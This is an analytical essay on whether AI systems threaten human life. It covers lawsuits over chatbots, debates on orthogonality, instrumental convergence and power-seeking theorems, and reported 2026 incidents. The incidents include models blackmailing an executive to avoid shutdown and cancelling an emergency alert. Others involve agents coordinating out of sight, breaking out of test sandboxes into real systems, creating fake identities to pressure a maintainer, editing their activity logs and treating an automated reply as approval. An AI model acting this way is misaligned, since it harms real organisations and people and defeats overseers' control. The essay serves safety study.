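Companies also have financial reasons to protect their users, because parents can cancel subscriptions and lawsuits are expensive. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reported that Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026 for at least $2.035 billion, alleging that the company had designed ChatGPT to "hook users". In late 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, and it must have lost some of its most enthusiastic users as a result.

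These incentives work only if the expected cost of a harmful feature exceeds its profit. Suppose a feature earns $50 million a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment. The expected cost is $20 million a year, so a company that cared only about money would keep the feature. If the chance rose to 5%, the expected cost would be $100 million and the company would drop it. A start-up that might not survive long enough to face a lawsuit has even less reason to worry about one.

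Oregon's complaint suggests that the pressure hasn't yet been enough. It cites tests in which the Youth AI Safety Institute gave ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18, more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In 25% of cases, the chatbot offered no hotline, professional or medical resource.

### Indifference, and a person's decision

None of this evidence supports the charge that these products are meant to kill people. Adam Raine paid for ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have lost nothing if he had lived. Character.AI's business would also have done better if all its users had stayed safe. Both products may have taken time from the boys' sleep, friendships and schoolwork, but neither company's business depended on their deaths.

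At most, the evidence could show that the companies were indifferent, pursuing growth without caring enough whether vulnerable users survived. Even that may be too strong for OpenAI, which trained ChatGPT to refer people to crisis hotlines. The Raines could reasonably reply that a company can care about safety and still give it too little weight when it conflicts with growth.

The threats are also indirect, because each death depended on a person's later decision. The families could challenge this by arguing that the decision wasn't free and informed. Garcia alleged that her son was too young to understand that the character wasn't real.

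The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, is harder to classify as a direct or indirect threat. His estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him she was trying to kill him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If he was too deluded to make an informed decision, the threat was closer to direct. But his conversations went on for weeks, and he could have responded to what he believed in many ways, whereas the nurse with the mislabelled syringe had only one step left and no reason to doubt the label.

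In the lawsuit most like the nurse's case, which Hindustan Times also mentions, parents are suing OpenAI because their daughter died after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce her epilepsy medication. If she trusted false advice that she had no good way to check, the threat was direct. The case doesn't involve attention or replacement, and bad medical advice can pose such a threat even when it comes from a product that makes no money and replaces nobody.

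## Harmful goals that nobody intended

An army decides what its drone is for, and a company decides what its chatbot is for. In the other version of the opposed-purpose argument, nobody decides on the harmful goal, which a system acquires in training. The argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.
2. Most goals give a system reason to stay in operation and gain resources.
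3. Training does not reliably produce the goals that its makers intend.
4. A capable enough system will act against people who stand in its way.

If all four are true, people could build a system that kills them while trying to build one that helps them. The system's goal wouldn't need to have anything to do with people. A system that only calculated digits of π could always calculate them faster with more computers, and running those computers might take the electricity that a hospital needs.

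People who make this argument differ in how sure they are. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Nick Bostrom hedges most of his claims, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that if someone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats a complaint by Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff that such warnings distract the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power that is already changing society. That may be true, but it would not show that the warnings are wrong.

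### Can an intelligent system have a pointless goal?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the first premise the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and final goals as separate axes, like the two at right angles on a graph. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Under the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

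Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept this for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. They reject it for general intelligence, the human kind, which includes stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may see that it is better to lose a battle to win the war.

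Müller and Cannon object that the argument needs both meanings of intelligence. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence but threatens nobody, because its calculations are limited to the board. In a story by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, a chess computer becomes dangerous when it realises that it could play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and it might conclude that killing everyone was the safest way to win. To reach that conclusion, it has to reason about things other than chess. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this wouldn't also question whether winning at chess matters so much. An adult playing against a small child, for example, can see that beating the child isn't the point.

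Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, an improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. On the usual account, the system can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances". But it apparently can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing a person hurts them and is therefore best avoided. Müller and Cannon consider this line between what the system can and can't think arbitrary.

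Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied within months that the original argument was "very much alive and kicking". One good reason to agree is that a system can have all these thoughts without acting on them. AlphaGo+++ would need to know that stabbing hurts people to predict that they would fight back, just as a con man needs to understand trust, but neither has to care. If the system then reviews its goal, it has to judge the goal by some standard, and if its only standard is winning at Go, the goal will pass.

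Müller and Cannon anticipate part of this reply. They accept that a system might have moral insight without moral motivation, but they want an argument that this is possible and that a system without motivation would be dangerous. The con man partly shows that insight without moral motivation is possible, at least in humans. AlphaGo+++ would still have some motivation, since it would be trying to win.

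Their objection is stronger when a system has several goals. People usually give up a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about, as when a chess player leaves a tournament to look after a sick daughter. A model that has learned many human concerns from human writing would have similar reasons to give up a goal.

The orthogonality thesis still holds as a claim about what is possible, but it gives no reason to think that harmful goals are likely. Gallow notes that a system trained for a particular task may well be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want.

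### Reasons to stay switched on

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have certain drives whatever their design, including drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called them drives because he expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom generalised this into instrumental convergence, the idea that such intermediate goals serve a wide range of final ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the idea with a robot that "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

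Yann LeCun thinks people who fear that AI will seize power wrongly imagine that it resembles them. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave humans their urges to survive and dominate, and that engineers have no need to put such urges into a machine.

Even without an urge to survive, Russell's robot has a reason to avoid being switched off if its goal is to deliver coffee and it can work out that being switched off would make it fail. LeCun's point still matters, because that reason lasts only until the robot has delivered the coffee, whereas a frightened animal wants to live whether or not it has anything to do. His argument also fits a robot that engineers design part by part better than it fits a language model. Nobody deliberately adds a survival instinct to a language model, but the model learns from text written by people, who have one.

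### A robot, an off switch and three rooms

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to show mathematically that the tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on machines being like people.

A robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, it shuts down permanently. If it turns right, it enters a corridor that leads to a kitchen, a library and a workshop, and it stays forever in whichever room it picks. A number called a reward measures how well each of the four endings serves the robot's goal. Delay does not reduce the reward, so only the ending matters.

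Suppose someone draws the four rewards independently from the same distribution, for instance evenly between 0 and 1. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in one case out of four, and turning right is best in the other three. With 99 rooms, the best choice would avoid shutdown 99% of the time. This happens because there are more ways for the robot's goal to favour a room than to favour shutdown, not because the robot fears death.

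The theorem also holds without random draws. A robot whose reward is 9 for shutdown, 5 for the kitchen, 3 for the library and 1 for the workshop turns left, to shutdown. But there are 24 ways to distribute these four numbers among the four endings, and in 18 of them the 9 goes to one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the initial rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour ending up somewhere else as favour any one particular final state. This is what they mean by a tendency of "most" goals. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most goals make it best to keep Pac-Man alive, even if they have nothing to do with scoring points.

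They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward that the best plan collects starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the robot is already there. E is the average over the goals the robot might have. The discount factor γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. Shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw.

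### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a robot that always makes the best choice in a world with a limited number of states, all of which it can observe. Real systems rarely behave optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other ways of choosing, as long as changing some setting can redirect the choice from one outcome to another. Suppose the robot at the fork picks its best ending half the time and a random ending the other half. Averaged over random goals, it would still end up in a room three times out of four.

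Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking in trained systems "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. A model that has only learned habits that happened to score well in training doesn't clearly meet that condition.

The robot's choice also depends on how much delay reduces the value of a reward. Suppose the robot reaches shutdown in one step but needs two steps to reach a room, the corridor has no reward, and each step of delay halves the value of what follows. The robot will then turn right only if a room is worth more than twice as much as shutdown. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, it does so in only three cases out of eight, so it would usually switch itself off.

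The theorem's most important assumption is its definition of "most", which counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice. AI designers usually try to specify good rewards, but the researchers worry that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Counting sheep

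The philosopher David Thorstad raised five challenges to theorems of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he raises three challenges against Turner and colleagues.

One objection is that engineers could apparently remove the threat by changing the floor plan. Thorstad's idea, adapted to the robot, is to replace the off switch with a dormitory of nine beds. The robot can never leave the dormitory, and in every bed it does nothing but count sheep. Nine of the twelve possible endings are now in the dormitory. By the same counting as before, the dormitory is the robot's best choice in nine cases out of twelve, so most robots would go there.

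If this conclusion is right, there is a very easy way to make AI safe. Those who reject it will probably say that a sophisticated robot would notice that all the beds are alike and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to this response, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting endings, which was the only reason to expect the robot to avoid the off switch.

A defender of the theorem could say that the kitchen and the library differ in ways that a goal might be about, such as food and books, while the beds don't. That seems right, but then the prediction depends on which differences a particular robot's goal is about, and to find that out, someone would have to study how the robot was trained.

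Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. He could also blackmail or murder her, and adding those options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. Similarly, if engineers have carefully trained a robot to accept shutdown, we can't treat the 18 rearrangements that would send it into a room as outcomes that nearly happened.

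His remaining objection is that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. The robot that goes into the library avoids shutdown and harms nobody. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they call this an extrapolation from their results and say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking in their sense disempowers anyone else. The theorem concerns the kind of power that the corridor gives the robot, which a system could seek for a beneficial goal such as curing malaria.

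### What random desires would favour

Gallow uses decision theory to examine instrumental convergence, starting from assumptions favorable to Bostrom. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational.

In a single decision between two options with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either option. If Sia had to choose between accepting and resisting shutdown, with nothing further to decide, it would be as likely to accept as to resist, because Gallow allows it to care about everything that distinguishes the two outcomes, including whether it resisted.

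A bias appears when one option leads to more choices than another. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. There might be ten prizes, with Sia having to take the last if it gets that far. It would then take the first prize only if it prefers it to each of the other nine. If its desires for the prizes are all drawn from the same distribution, it waits nine times out of ten. This closely resembles the robot's preference for the corridor, so Gallow and Turner's group agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest.

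They differ on survival. Gallow offers Sia a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, because only playing leads to further decisions. So, other things being equal, random desires favour playing, and an agent biased towards having more choices can still be reckless with its life.

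Gallow also finds that an agent with random desires tends to choose options that leave less to chance, and in many decisions tends to keep its present desires. Suppose that Sia can keep its desires and later choose prize A or prize B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three possible outcomes. If each outcome is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three. A system with this tendency would be hard to correct, since people might want to switch it off to change its goals.

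*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this last result as a claim about rationality, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail at any goal it still has. A medical student who loses interest in surgery and becomes a baker is not irrational for not operating. But while she still wants to be a surgeon, she has a reason to refuse a pill that would make her want to bake instead. An AI system might likewise resist having its goal changed, whether or not rationality requires it to.

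Gallow finds no general bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation, better technology and resources. He adds that a bias toward something doesn't make it probable. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. The argument for convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and the paper casts doubt on whether the existing accounts support a dangerous kind of convergence.

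Instrumental convergence still holds in a conditional form. If a system plans ahead, and shutdown would stop it from achieving something its goal still requires, it has a reason to avoid shutdown. Other parts of its goals may outweigh that reason. In one of Gallow's examples, a system's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Taking over the world first would be a mistake because it would delay the milk.

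### How far training misses

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't reliably choose the goals of a modern AI system, because engineers train the system and don't write its goals line by line. They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and one result was a taste for sugar, which helped them find energy-rich food. Their descendants then invented sweeteners with no calories. Nobody could easily have predicted diet drinks from selection for leaving more descendants, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI system's goals to be at least as far from what its trainers reward.

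An obvious weakness of the analogy is that evolution wasn't trying to produce anything, whereas engineers can look at what training has produced, change the rewards and try again. But this helps only if they notice the problem in time. As Thorstad acknowledges, models are hard to interpret, and a system with harmful goals might have reason to hide them.

Training sometimes fails to produce the intended goal. Besides the models that learned to fool a timer, Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also developed a goal of collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many, and then cut down the forest where there were few.

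Thorstad objects that a misdirected goal would cause a catastrophe only if the error were very serious. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drank green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would die. A catastrophic system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value some other goal so highly that the goal outweighs that harm, which he calls rapid swamping. He says that no known example of a misdirected goal comes close to an error this serious, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

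Thorstad also thinks language models are less likely to make such errors. In an example from Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to everyone alive to test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours, it answered that it would not, because its aim would be to reduce suffering and save lives.

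This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but weaker evidence about how a machine would act. A language model could probably explain why fooling a timer doesn't make a program run faster, yet one learned in training to fool the timer. A model trained on a great deal of moral advice can give the right answer whether or not it tends to act that way.

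The premise that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals is the best supported of the four, if it is taken to mean no more than that. Yudkowsky and Soares need a stronger premise, because they expect the errors in very capable systems to be large and fatal. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown this. But his reassurance also relies partly on extrapolation, because the systems in his examples were too weak to do much harm however badly their training had gone.

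### When acting against people would pay

It is easy to slide from the claim that power would be useful to a system to the claim that the system will take it by force. Thorstad separates three claims that often travel under the name of instrumental convergence:

- Certain things, such as money or power, would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
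- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to get his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligence would have to give up little to acquire power. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this reply assumes something about the system's desires, which Bostrom says nobody should do.

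The better a system can do by working with people, the less it has to gain by trying to overpower them. Suppose 100 stands for complete success at its goal and 0 for complete failure, and an attempt to overpower people would end in one or the other. If the system could reach 60 by working with people, the attempt would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 60%. If the system could reach 99, that chance would have to be above 99%.

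Now suppose the system also cares about people, and counts a successful takeover as a loss of 50. Success is then worth 50, less than the 60 it could get by cooperating, so it will cooperate even if it is certain to win. In catastrophic underweighting, training might reduce this loss to 10. Success would then be worth 90, and the system would attack if its chance of winning was above two in three. In rapid swamping, the value of its goal might grow 100-fold while the loss stays at 50. Success would then be worth 9,950 and cooperation 6,000, so the system would again attack if its chance of winning was just above 60%.

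The example shows why people who make this argument care so much about capability. A system's chance of success can rise as it becomes more capable, even if its goals stay the same, so it could behave well for years and then stop. The example also shows why the premise is not always true. A capable system will leave people alone if it can achieve nearly all of its goals with their help, or if its goals give enough weight to what happens to them.

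Bostrom expects conflict mainly because human beings might threaten an AI system and "certainly constitute physical resources". Yudkowsky similarly argues that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Both arguments are most plausible when the system's goal has no limit, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible, because the system would never have enough resources. Even then, people could be useful to it. Gallow suggests that a plan to exterminate humanity might leave a great deal to chance, because it depends on how humans respond, and that a world without other decision-makers might offer the system fewer choices.

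So the claim that a capable system will act against people should be limited to systems that have goals people's continued control would seriously obstruct, care too little about people to hold back, and have a good enough chance of winning. This narrower claim supports the conclusion that such a system may threaten life without anyone intending it, but not Yudkowsky's claim that everyone would probably die.

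The danger also depends on what people decide. Müller and Cannon, who reject the argument for extinction, accept that highly capable AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly. Bad design could easily produce a goal that nobody intended. Engineers who limited a system's goals and access would reduce both its reasons for conflict and its chance of winning one.

### What to look for in real models

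Gallow concludes that people can't easily identify the dangers of AI "from the armchair". The version of each premise that withstands criticism suggests something researchers could look for in real models.

| Surviving claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A very capable system can have a harmful goal | Models that explain correctly why an act is wrong and still do it | Harmful goals that become harder to train into a model as it becomes more capable |
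| Some goals give a system reason to avoid shutdown | Models that resist shutdown when it would stop them finishing a task, but accept it afterwards | Models that accept shutdown even when the task will fail |
| Training can produce goals that nobody intended | An unwanted tendency that persists in unfamiliar situations | Tendencies that disappear when training covers more situations |
| Some systems would harm people to achieve their goals | Models that do harm when it helps with a task and avoid it when it doesn't | Models that refuse to do harm however much it would help |

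It would be easy to read too much into a single result of any of these kinds. A model that resists shutdown might only be imitating a robot from a novel, and a model that accepts it may have learned to do so only in situations that look like its training.

It is hard to tell from a system's good behaviour why it behaves well. In the example with a takeover worth 100 and cooperation worth 60, a system that cares nothing for people but has only a 30% chance of winning will cooperate, and so will a system that would never harm anyone. To tell them apart, researchers would have to put both in a situation where doing harm seemed certain to work, without either recognising that it was a test.

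## What models have done in tests and incidents

In June 2025, for a study called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to email at fictional firms and let them send messages on their own. The models' assigned goals were harmless, such as a vague instruction to serve American interests (DLA Piper, 2025).

In the best-known version, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

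In another version of the test, the executive was stuck in a server room without enough oxygen, and an automatic alert was about to summon the emergency services. The model had permission to cancel alerts, intended for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled this alert in at least some runs. If the situation had been real, this would have directly threatened the executive's life.

Fox 5 NY's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* noted that the extreme scenarios were fictional and that Anthropic was publishing its methods so that others could try to replicate the results. The researchers called the server room scenario contrived. They had closed off the ethical ways for a model to reach its goal, so it had to choose between failing and doing harm. The lack of ethical options is a fair criticism of the blackmail figures, since real employees can usually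 complain to someone. It is a weaker criticism of the server room scenario, because the man would have lived if the model had done nothing.

Critics also say that models recognise such tests and do what they think is expected. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. So recognising a test may make a model look safer than it is. But the gap doesn't prove that the belief changed the behaviour, because a model that was going to refuse anyway might be more inclined to call the situation a test.

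Two questions help separate the model's part in a case like this from the setting's: whether a correct configuration would have prevented the harm, and whether another model in the same configuration would have behaved differently. In the server room, an alarm that an email program couldn't cancel would have saved the man whichever model was in charge. The researchers' advice also concerned configuration. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* quotes them urging caution about giving current models sensitive information and little human oversight. But blackmail rates differed between models in the same fictional office, so the setting doesn't fully explain the blackmail.

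### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents were attacking real systems. OpenAI was then testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

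Many agents had tasks that couldn't be done. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most agents had already worked out their flag without breaking into anything, but they had read about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its flag, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

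Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found that they joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

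A better configuration would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI had run the tests without many of the safeguards it puts on its products. It later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both estimates are the company's own, and it made them when it already knew what to look for.

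But OpenAI had tested the barrier around the agents, and the agents got through it using flaws that nobody had known about. To configure the barrier correctly, OpenAI would have had to find those flaws first or act on other warnings. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May.

It is harder to say whether another model would have done the same. An internal research model was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe their surroundings became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. The company therefore blames the model's tendencies as well as its own security, and it paused some of its training afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part and copied some private test data to a public page. METR couldn't run the internal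 model, so no outsider has compared the two models under the same conditions.

### Three models that were told they were offline

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and the firm that provided the exercises had misunderstood each other.

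| Model | What it did | What it did after signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, and got into a security company | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
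| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

A correct configuration would have prevented all three break-ins. None of the models forced its way out, so without the connection they would have had no real systems to attack. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have been enough to prevent them.

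The right-hand column suggests that behavior also depends on the model, and that the newest model behaved best. But each model was doing a different exercise and came across different clues. The research model stopped after finding that the system it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise. The other two may have had weaker evidence that they were outside their exercises. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases that nobody designed as a comparison.

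Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it wasn't on the real internet, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but Mythos 5 took it as proof that somebody had staged the systems.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the models, but the conclusion fits the research model well and Mythos 5 fairly well. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and this never led it to stop. Anthropic says in one place that Opus 4.7 kept going because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

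### The British test with an open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran seven models through a total of 122 simulated break-ins. It deliberately left the internet connected so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker could, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

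In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It created several fake people to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

The Institute's figures allow a rough comparison of the models:

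| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About 21% of Mythos 5's runs went wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If runs were equally likely to go wrong with either model and every run was independent, Mythos 5 would do at least this much worse by chance less than one time in 50. But the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a single agent's behaviour could have made several runs go wrong.

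The configuration was also at fault. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but they didn't cover what the agents could do on the open internet, as OpenAI noted in its account. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its scope. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and those might well have stopped the attempts on real people.

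But the errors don't explain every case, because some agents acted this way even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

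### The same simulation with three OpenAI models

In September, AISI published a better comparison. It tested three OpenAI models in simulations where they could attack software outside the scope of a security test, with no live systems at risk. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

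The setting did matter, but the differences between the three rates suggest that it was not the only factor. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks "occasionally", so the rate was above zero but probably below 29.2%.

Skill may explain part of the gap between the models, since an agent has to be able to finish an attack as well as be willing to start one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test on a well-defended simulated network. Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Sol may therefore have started some attacks in the September simulation that it couldn't finish. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because AISI also found that Astra took various unsanctioned actions, such as creating fake identities,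 more often than the older models.

Astra was also the only one of the three that asked for permission, which it often did before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. This approval was only nominal, because no person had given it. Astra might be easier to control than Sol, which never asked, if a company sent such questions to an employee with time to answer them.

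OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. In realistic browsing and office tasks, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to do things such as make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. Which model is safer seems to depend on the setting, so a good record in one setting is a poor guide to another.

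Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model AISI had tested in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, meaning it took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve its goal. Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

According to AISI, the main weakness of its September result is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation. A model that notices them might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or it might behave better because somebody is probably watching. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

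### No recorded deaths

None of these reports records an injury or death caused by an agent acting on its own. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, and Scientific American reported that the maintainer had rejected the code. The damage at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's report consisted of compromised systems, stolen credentials and exposed data. According to Help Net Security, the Australian prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files.

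These reports cover only language-model agents that broke into computers, so they exclude deaths involving other automated systems, such as the one in the 2018 Uber self-driving car crash.

The absence of deaths is only mildly reassuring, because the agents had little opportunity to kill anyone. None of the reports describes an agent controlling medical equipment, a vehicle or a power station. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more harm in other circumstances. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

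Of these mistakes, the one Mythos 5 made about the date may be the most worrying for human life. Suppose an agent with the same false belief got into a hospital's network and switched off the pumps to complete its exercise. It would directly threaten patients' lives without any hostile purpose, because it had wrongly concluded that the patients did not exist. A correct configuration could prevent this by keeping the agent off the network. A more careful model might also check before switching off a pump, but none of these cases tested that.

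### What the agents were after

The agents' actions are much clearer than their goals. Anthropic "saw no evidence" of a model pursuing a goal of its own in its six runs. AISI likewise says its agents acted to complete the task it had set them. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't explain why completing the task outweighed everything else.

The Hugging Face attack offers better clues because it lasted for days. Agents kept working after they had their flags, so retrieving the flag can't have been their only aim. Their behaviour fits a learned goal of satisfying the scorer, but it would also fit a habit of never giving up, which training could have strengthened without giving the agents any goal beyond the task.

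Some of the agents also falsified the record of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, most of which came from small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote only about fooling the automatic scorer, not human supervisors, and they didn't seem to try to disguise their written reasoning, which humans could read.

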